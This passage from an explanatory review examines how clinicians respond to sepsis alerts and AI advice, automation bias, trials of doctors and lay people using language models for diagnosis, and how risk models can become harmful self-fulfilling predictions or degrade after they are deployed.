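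Whether clinicians responded promptly depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Those in the emergency department were 22% more likely to respond within three hours than those elsewhere, and clinicians who had recently dealt with another TREWS alert were also more likely to do so. Clinicians dismissed the alert for 712 (29%) of the 2,463 septic patients whose alert was answered promptly and who went on to receive at least four days of antibiotics. Dismissal did depend on the patient, and was more common for those who were younger, lacked typical symptoms of sepsis or were severely ill in general. It was also more common in the evening and at night.

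How staff respond to a sepsis alert matters for patients without typical symptoms, because staff are likely to miss their sepsis without one. Staff probably act on less than 71% of alerts for patients whom nobody is treating yet.

When clinicians confirmed a sepsis alert within three hours, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed the alert or did not respond in time, among septic patients with no earlier antibiotic order. The alert may not have caused this difference, because doctors find it easiest to confirm obvious sepsis, which they would treat quickly anyway. A companion study of deaths has the same problem. Some of the researchers and the university stood to earn money from the system.

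### Too many alerts

At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were less likely to respond promptly to TREWS alerts when their unit had received many of them in the previous 24 hours. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but workload could also explain it, because units with many alerts are probably busier. The analysis adjusted for new admissions, which capture only part of the workload.

TREWS made less work for staff than the older ESM v1 did at Michigan. ESM v1 raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations there, and about one in eight was correct. About one in four TREWS alerts was correct, even though sepsis was less than a third as common in its data. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Kathleen Blake of the American Medical Association told Smith that clinicians responded because they had come to trust the alerts, and noted that the developers credit the display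 of reasons for each alert. But nobody tested TREWS without the reasons, and the low number of false alerts explains the high response rate just as well.

Clinicians can also have good reason to ignore some alerts. At Tufts, ESM v2 produced 24 false alerts for each correct one when the researchers scored every prediction. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, a nurse who checked all 25 would spend more than six hours to find one patient with sepsis, whom a colleague might already be treating.

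### Who receives the alert and what they can do

A nurse who receives an alert can check the patient more closely, but in most hospitals a doctor has to prescribe the antibiotics. TREWS therefore lets a nurse screen an alert first and pass it on if the patient shows signs of a new infection or confusion. This extra step can delay the response to a correct alert. Before each hospital switched the alerts on, educators met its clinicians, recruited some of them to promote the system, and worked out how it would fit into the daily routine. The 89% response rate was achieved with that whole programme, and a hospital that buys only the software shouldn't expect to match it.

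Staff also have limited time to respond, so a more sensitive alarm can lead them to find fewer sick patients. In a hypothetical hospital, one nurse on a response team can assess 24 patients a day. At a high threshold, the alarm goes off for 24 patients, six of whom have sepsis, and the nurse sees them all. At a lower threshold, it goes off for 48 patients, eight of whom have sepsis. If the nurse answers alerts in the order they arrive, she reaches half of the patients and finds about four with sepsis, two fewer than before. Answering the highest scores first would avoid this loss, but only if she can see all the alerts together.

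The dismissals of TREWS alerts in the evening and at night may have a similar cause. The researchers suggest that emergency departments fill up during the day and stay crowded past midnight, and that dismissing an alert then seems quicker than working through it.

### When the model is wrong

Records of live alerts cannot show what clinicians would have decided without the model, so researchers have turned to experiments with written cases. Jabbour and colleagues published a large one in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, and The Hospitalist describes its design. In 13 American states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. For some cases they also saw a model's prediction, and half the participants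 got an explanation with it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

McKnight's Senior Living gives the results. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

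Without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times the 2.9 points by which the standard model raised it. If a hospital's model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, it would lower clinicians' accuracy overall once the second group exceeded about 20% of patients, since 2.9 × 0.80 is roughly 11.3 × 0.20. With explanations, the limit would be about a third of patients.

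Adding explanations improved clinicians' performance by about two points over the biased model alone, which was not statistically significant, even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they openly showed that a model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. However, participants had no patient to examine and little time to learn how a model behaved. Clinicians who met the same bias every week might come to recognise it.

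Training doctors in AI did not fully protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower than the other. Because the other group received correct suggestions, the difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial cannot show whether doctors would have done better with no advice.

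### Advice about doses

Clinicians treat advice about doses differently from a suggested diagnosis, partly because they can accept some of the advice and reject the rest. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied 24 intensive-care clinicians using the AI Clinician, a system that learned from past records to recommend fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. Each clinician decided on treatment for four patients from stored records while thinking aloud. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

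Participants' combination of fluids and vasopressors matched the system's 33% of the time when they hadn't seen its advice and about 42% of the time when they had, whether or not the advice came with an explanation. However, they found the system more useful when it listed the measurements behind its advice. Everyone saw the four versions in the same order, so practice may have affected these comparisons.

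In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. The largest group, twelve, did what the researchers call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the system, they agreed with its recommendation on fluids or on vasopressors, but not both. One first accepted a recommendation to start vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Of the remaining five, some accepted or rejected the advice as a whole, and the others accepted some part of it every time.

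A test on past records can at best estimate what would happen if clinicians followed the system's recommendations. When clinicians instead compromise between their own judgment and the recommendation, patients receive a treatment that differs from both. Agreement with the usual choice of senior doctors fell from 63% without the system to 50% with it, yet few of the unusual decisions fully matched the system's advice. No correct dose exists to compare these decisions with, so nobody knows whether the compromises were better or worse, or whether the seven who ignored the system were wise to do so.

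In a larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each chose exact doses for 16 patients. They had no advice for some patients, the doses other doctors had prescribed for others, and the AI Clinician's recommendation, with or without an explanation, for the rest. Fluid doses differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the recommendation alone, 85 ml when they also saw an explanation, and 70 ml when they saw other doctors' doses. The last difference was not statistically significant. Because these figures count changes in either direction, they cannot show whether the advice improved prescribing.

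Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the accompanying advice. A hospital that surveys its staff about a tool will therefore learn little about how the tool changes what they prescribe.

The same group at Imperial College London then tested whether doctors would stop unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each assessed six simulated patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves, making four safe and two extreme under- or overdoses. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a second opinion are included. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

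The rates at which doctors stop unsafe and safe recommendations both matter, because a usable system would rarely give dangerous advice. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors behaving as in the simulation would stop about eight of them, along with 287 safe ones. In practice they might stop fewer of both. A third of the advice in the simulation was dangerous, the errors were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. After months of sensible advice, doctors would probably check less carefully.

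*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of these doctors looked. They looked at the system's screen more often when its advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, against 704 for safe advice). Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose and very little to the explanations beside it. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a real difference. But it fits the other results, in which doctors seem to judge advice mainly against their own idea of the right dose. If so, explanations do little to help a doctor who has no firm idea of the right dose.

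### Doctors with language models

The problem of joint accuracy is extreme with language models, because some of them score far above doctors on written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians worked on up to six difficult cases in an hour. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the rest had only their usual resources, such as reference websites. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

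Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though that score came from only three runs through the six cases, using instructions the researchers had refined. Many of the physicians had hardly used a language model before. They had access to better answers than their own, but either did not get them from the model or did not use them.

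A later trial suggests that much of the problem was how physicians worked with the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then pasted in both the case and their answers, and received a summary of where they and the model agreed and disagreed.

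| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the model's analysis | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Working with the model clearly helped the physicians here. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from seeing the case a second time, but that cannot explain the 85%, which came from different physicians. The physicians still did not outperform the model, so their knowledge added nothing measurable to its answers. The model's analysis was also less independent than the researchers intended. It appeared to shift towards the physician's answers when the model received them with the case, even though the model's instructions were to analyse the case first.

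Working with a language model has also helped in other trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. That trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, so the model was as old as the one in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Students may gain more than doctors. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students got 77.5% of answers right with a language model and 32.4% without one.

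The most realistic of these experiments used spoken consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' three best guesses included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up, which favored the assistant in the comparison. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes it.

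This study also recorded what the assistant would have suggested in consultations where doctors could not see its suggestions. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time without seeing it and 55.8% of the time after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion would therefore exaggerate automation bias, because misleading symptoms can independently lead doctors and the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis.

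The evidence that AI assistance helps doctors is much stronger for finding things in images than for open-ended diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concludes that it helps with the first but has not improved the second. Later results make the conclusion about diagnosis too pessimistic. The review excluded preprints and counted only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. During colonoscopy, a program that marks possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

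A likely reason for the difference is that a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis may take tests and hours. But relying on the marks may make doctors worse at finding spots themselves. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection rate without such a program fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using one routinely. The study compared periods before and after, so some other change may explain the drop. If routine use did cause it, the accuracy of a doctor working alone can also change, and a hospital would notice the loss when the software failed.

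### Members of the public with language models

When lay people use a model, their answers fall even further short of the model's own accuracy than doctors' answers do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to decide what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024), and a control group used any method they liked, mostly internet searches.

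The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenario, but in about 69% when conversing with participants. Participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points in the conversations and by at least another 34 in the final answers.

The transcripts help to explain both losses. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. Models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers,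 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely able to pick out the correct suggestions.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used models, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The control group's advantage at naming conditions is harder to explain than the loss of accuracy itself, because people who search the internet also have to select from many suggestions.

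Bean and colleagues also tried two tests without human participants that might have predicted the failure. The models' scores on medical examination questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using those models. Language models playing patients got better results than real people did, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Simulated patients apparently describe their symptoms more completely than people do, or make better use of the answers.

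Models have improved a great deal since these trials. In October 2026, Revell reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a new Microsoft system, which simulates a panel of experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This result compares the tool with doctors. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model scored 92% and doctors scored 74%, but giving doctors the model raised their score by two points.

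## Risk scores, treatment effects and self-fulfilling predictions

Even when doctors act on a correct prediction, patients benefit only if the treatment works for them. A risk score is a poor guide to whether it will, because developers train the score on outcomes that include the effects of whatever treatment past patients received.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely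 than others to die of pneumonia.

The rule was true of the records because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept their death rate low. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not see what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that they could change.

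Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It also rated asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

A retrospective evaluation does not catch this error, because the asthma patients in the test data went to intensive care as well. Correcting the weight would probably lower the AUROC slightly. To see what the model estimates, let Y₁ be the outcome a patient would have with a treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it, with Y = 1 for death. Let π₀(x) be the share of past patients with findings x whom doctors treated. If x includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, then

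P(Y = 1 | x) = π₀(x) × P(Y₁ = 1 | x) + [1 − π₀(x)] × P(Y₀ = 1 | x).

Suppose, with invented figures, that asthma patients with pneumonia have a 5% risk of dying if treated in intensive care and a 25% risk if sent home, and that doctors send 95% of them to intensive care. Their recorded death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, the model correctly gives asthma patients a lower risk. But a doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs to know the 25% risk of dying there.

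### High risk and high benefit

Hospitals often use risk scores to decide whom to treat first, assuming that the patients at highest risk will benefit most. This is true if a treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths lowers a 40% risk of death by ten percentage points and a 4% risk by one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which doctors expect to help everyone somewhat and people at high risk of heart disease the most.

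The assumption often fails in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant may be very likely to die with or without ECMO. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant may also be very likely to die, yet benefit from ECMO. Both patients could have the same mortality score.

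Three invented patients show what this means for a sepsis alarm.

| Patient | Risk of death if antibiotics start in six hours | Risk if they start now | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock and terminal cancer | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
| Septic shock, otherwise healthy | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Mild infection | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |

A nurse who followed a score that predicted death perfectly would go to the first patient, although going to the second would do ten times as much good.

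### How much earlier antibiotics help

The value of a sepsis alarm depends on how much patients benefit from starting treatment some hours sooner. In the invented hospital used to illustrate the deaths-averted formula, earlier treatment lowered mortality by three percentage points. The evidence suggests that this is too high for most patients.

The best-known estimate comes from New York State, which began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) covered 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals, and 22.8% of the patients died. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity, each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.06). For patients this ill, that means the risk of death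 was about 0.7 percentage points higher per hour. The association appeared stronger in patients who needed vasopressors. The time to finish the first large dose of fluid had no clear association with death.

In the invented hospital, only 10% of septic patients die. If the whole association is causal, giving antibiotics two hours earlier would lower their mortality by about 0.7 percentage points, and the alarm would avert 0.33 deaths per 10,000 admissions instead of 1.44. Lowering mortality by three percentage points would require giving antibiotics about ten hours earlier.

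The association may not be causal. Each hour's delay in taking a blood culture was also associated with 4% higher odds of death, even though a culture is a test and not a treatment. This may be only because the protocols required staff to take the culture before giving antibiotics, so a delay in one usually meant a delay in the other. But both delays could also reflect something else, such as how busy the department was. Confounding can distort the result in either direction. Treating the sickest patients first hides any benefit of faster treatment, but patients with vague symptoms wait longer and may be more likely to die for other reasons, which makes the benefit look larger than it is.

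Adjusting for recorded differences between patients can greatly change the estimated effect of a treatment. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* (2026), a study of 15,317 emergency patients, 35.9% of those given antibiotics within an hour died, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. After adjustment, the rate of death was 6% lower with early treatment, or roughly two percentage points, compared with 11.5 points before adjustment. If recorded differences between the two groups explain most of the gap, unrecorded differences could plausibly explain the rest.

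Other observational studies disagree about whether antibiotic timing is associated with patient outcomes at all. *The association between time to antibiotics and relevant clinical outcomes* (2015) and *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* (2020) followed emergency patients at several hospitals and found no association. *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control* (2022) found higher mortality with delay, in patients with and without shock. It also cites two earlier meta-analyses that reached opposite conclusions, one from observed deaths and the other including risk-adjusted results. *Septic shock in the prehospital setting* (2024) cites a high estimate, that mortality in septic shock rises by 35% with each hour of delay.

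Randomised trials avoid the confounding, and some have tested earlier antibiotics by having ambulance crews give them. In *Prehospital Administration of Antibiotics for Patients with Suspected Severe Infection*, El-Menyar, Al-Hassani and colleagues (2026) combined the two trials that reported short-term deaths and found a risk ratio of 0.96 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.23). Seven studies of adults with sepsis, most of them observational, gave 0.82 (0.69 to 0.99). El-Menyar and colleagues think the difference may come from confounding and how the studies selected patients, and they rate the certainty of all this evidence as very low.

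The trials do not rule out a small benefit. In one of them, PHANTASi, one group received antibiotics 26 minutes before arriving at hospital and the other 70 minutes after, a difference of 96 minutes. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, giving antibiotics 96 minutes earlier lowers them by about 6%. These trials cannot distinguish an effect that small from no effect. Their results fit poorly with an effect of 35% an hour, but that figure was for septic shock, whereas PHANTASi enrolled people with suspected infection.

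Fast treatment probably matters most for patients in shock, whom staff are least likely to overlook. An alarm would therefore mainly speed up treatment for people who gain little from getting it hours earlier. Pressure to treat quickly may also lead doctors to give antibiotics to patients who do not need them, which promotes resistance.

### Harmful predictions that come true

A sepsis alarm prompts doctors to treat more patients. Other risk scores lead them to treat fewer, for instance when a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects. If doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts a bad outcome, the prediction can help cause that outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

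In their hypothetical clinical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours do worse, so doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, while those who gain little still receive it. The difference in survival between the two groups widens, so the model appears to predict survival very well.

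Doctors do use scores this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The researchers do not show that it has harmed anyone.

The proof covers a simple case, with one yes/no finding x, one yes/no treatment, and Y = 1 now meaning survival. The old treatment policy π₀ treats everyone or no one. The new policy treats a patient when the model's prediction f(x) is above a threshold λ:

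π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise.

The proof also assumes that the new policy treats one group and not the other, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that some patients in each group survive and some die. A model is "self-fulfilling" if its AUROC under π_f is at least as high as under π₀. It is "harmful" if the expected outcome of either group is worse under π_f than under π₀. The theorem says that the model is self-fulfilling whenever

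P(Y₁ = 1 | x) ≥ P(Y₀ = 1 | x) for both values of x,

which means that the treatment never lowers the chance of survival. The model harms a group if the old policy treated that group, the new one does not, and the treatment would have raised its chance of survival. A hospital meets both conditions if it has been giving everyone a treatment that helps everyone, and then withdraws it from the patients with the worst predicted survival. The result does not depend on how accurate the model was on past records, so neither a high AUROC nor external validation protects against it.

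A hypothetical example with two groups of 100 patients each shows how large the problem can be. With treatment, 40 patients in group A and 70 in group B survive. Without treatment, 10 in group A and 65 in group B survive. Developers train a model on records from a period when everyone was treated, so it predicts 40% survival for group A and 70% for group B. Doctors then treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Group A therefore goes untreated, and the total number of survivors falls from 110 to 80.

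The AUROC is the share of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died that the model orders correctly. The model orders a pair correctly if the survivor is from group B and the patient who died is from group A. Patients from the same group have equal scores, so a pair from one group counts as half.

- Before: (70 × 60 + ½ × (40 × 60 + 70 × 30)) / (110 × 90) = 6,450 / 9,900 = 0.65.
- After: (70 × 90 + ½ × (10 × 90 + 70 × 30)) / (80 × 120) = 7,800 / 9,600 = 0.81.

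The same calculation for every possible policy gives the following results.

| Whom doctors treat | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | Total | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 70 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Group A only | 40 | 65 | 105 | 0.63 |
| Group B only (the model's policy) | 10 | 70 | 80 | 0.81 |
| No one | 10 | 65 | 75 | 0.79 |

If the hospital could treat only 100 people, treating group A would save 25 more lives than treating group B, but it would also give the model its lowest AUROC.

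A calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for group A and only 10% survived, but it could not show whether the change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated in use only if, for every x, the policy treats patients as before or the treatment has no effect. A model that changes anyone's outcome, for better or worse, therefore loses its calibration.

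The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data, but that makes matters worse here. The retrained model predicts 10% survival for group A, which is accurate for untreated patients and gives doctors even more reason not to treat them. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same cycle with ECMO. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient, just below the hospital's 10% minimum for using ECMO. Such patients then die without ECMO, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If the machines improve in the meantime, the hospital never finds out that these patients could now survive.

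Even a correct prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether treatment would have worked. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases where acting on a prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have saved her. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. This would help, but doctors probably choose to treat those who look stronger than their records suggest, so survival among these patients would overstate how much treatment could help the others.

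Nobody knows how often harmful self-fulfilling predictions occur in practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran numerical experiments without patient data. Harmful models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUROC of some rose by more than 0.1. The paper leaves open what happens when a model uses many findings about each patient, or when doctors already tailor treatment to the patient, as most do. The self-fulfilling effect would be weaker if doctors overrode the score or only partly followed it, as many did in the experiments on dosing advice.

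### When a useful alert appears to fail

The reverse happens when doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment works. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not fall, and the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

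In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, a model flags 100 as high-risk. If staff did not respond to the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would have the event the model predicts. Staff do respond, and they prevent 20 of the 40 events among flagged patients.

| | Silent deployment | Staff respond to alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the 900 not flagged | 20 | 20 |
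| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |

The ward has a third fewer events, and the model's measured sensitivity and PPV have both dropped. Suppose the hospital retrains the model on these patients and alerts staff only when the predicted risk is above 30%. The patients flagged by the original model now have a recorded risk of 20%, so the new model doesn't trigger alerts for them. Staff stop intervening, and the 20 events they had been preventing occur again.

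Van Amsterdam and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a similar setting, where doctors give high-risk patients a treatment that nobody received before. Under their assumptions, a fall in AUROC means the model helped patients, and a rise means it harmed them. They point out that American and European regulators plan to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance, which could lead a hospital to keep a harmful model or withdraw a useful one.

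They also suggest that models such as ESM v1 at the University of Michigan might have had poor results because their alerts led staff to prevent sepsis. This is unlikely at Michigan, where the model flagged 843 patients with sepsis and missed 1,709. For its true sensitivity to have been even 60%, it would have had to flag about 2,560 patients who were going to develop sepsis, and staff would have had to prevent sepsis in about 1,720 of them. No known response to an alert prevents two thirds of sepsis cases.

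Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how preventing the outcomes a model predicts can harm models trained on the resulting records. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers varied how often clinicians acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked, changed the recorded outcomes to match, and then trained or retrained models on the altered records. To compare models fairly, they set each one's threshold to give a sensitivity of 90%.

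| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a mortality model once after use | It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Create a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | It lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | Each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it. The records then include patients who had every sign of failing kidneys but survived, so a new mortality model trained on those records underestimates how dangerous these signs are. A hospital can therefore make a model less accurate before building it. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid describing this as a "model-eat-model world".

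The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about clinicians and treatments, which the researchers acknowledge are rarely known in advance. The damage depends on how many outcomes the model changes. The hypothetical sepsis alarm that averts 1.44 of 40 deaths would barely alter the records, while an alert that prevented half of all kidney injuries would alter them a great deal. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario. They recommend that developers simulate their updating plan at each hospital. They also recommend that hospitals track when and how predictions influence care, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023).

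Scotland's health service has had to deal with this problem in SPARRA, a score it calculates for a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the coming year, which family doctors can see. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) describes the fourth version, which was trained on data from years when doctors already had the third. If doctors had given extra care to people with some risk factor and kept them out of hospital, the new version would underestimate the risk from that factor, and those people might lose the extra care. The developers therefore show doctors the higher of the two scores, although this makes AUROC and calibration slightly worse. This is a precaution, because they did not measure whether the third version had prevented any admissions. It could become less practical with each new version, because taking the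 highest of several scores pushes the estimates up.

### Correcting the measured accuracy

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to recover a model's true accuracy while staff are acting on its alerts. They assume that the model affects care only through alerts, so events among unflagged patients stay the same. The events that staff prevented can then be added back among flagged patients:

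true PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the tool on the event rate / share of patients flagged).

In the invented ward, the tool flagged 10% of patients and lowered the event rate from 6% to 4%, an effect of −0.02. The true PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, the same as in the silent deployment. In simulations, the method recovered sensitivity, specificity and PPV well, even where the uncorrected PPV was about 65% too low.

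The effect of the tool is hard to estimate, but a hospital wants to know it when deciding whether to use the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how many more patients receive the treatment after the model is introduced and how well the treatment works in them. This requires a reliable estimate of the treatment effect, which usually comes from records and so depends on there being no unmeasured confounding. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas sepsis alarms make hundreds.

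A simpler approach is to include treatment as one of the model's inputs, but this can make its risk estimates more misleading. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so an ordinary model learns to associate treatment with higher risk and raises the predicted risk of patients whom the treatment is protecting. Hospitals could also withhold the model's output for a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy in them, although this becomes hard to justify once the model is part of standard care.

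### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

For treatment decisions, Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend prediction under intervention, which estimates P(Y_t = 1 | x), the risk for a patient with findings x if doctors give treatment t. The pneumonia model would give two risks for a patient with asthma, 5% in intensive care and 25% at home, instead of a single risk of 6% under doctors' past treatment choices. These estimates would stay valid if doctors changed whom they treated, as long as the treatments worked as before.

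One way to build such a model is inverse probability weighting. Analysts estimate each past patient's probability of receiving the treatment they got, then weight the patient by one divided by that probability. If 95 of 100 asthma patients went to intensive care and five went home, each of the five counts as 20 people, so they stand in for all 100. Their weighted outcomes then show what would have happened if everyone had gone home.

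This works only if there is no unmeasured confounding. If doctors sent home the five patients who looked strongest, and nobody recorded how they looked, weighting them by 20 would underestimate the risk at home. There must also be enough comparable patients who received each treatment. Five patients are too few for a useful estimate, and if every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, the records would contain no information about their risk at home. Finally, the treatment must be well defined. "Early antibiotics" could mean within one hour or within six, and a model that mixes the two won't correctly predict the risk under either.

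Researchers can also model the benefit directly, as the average treatment effect among patients with the same findings:

τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x].

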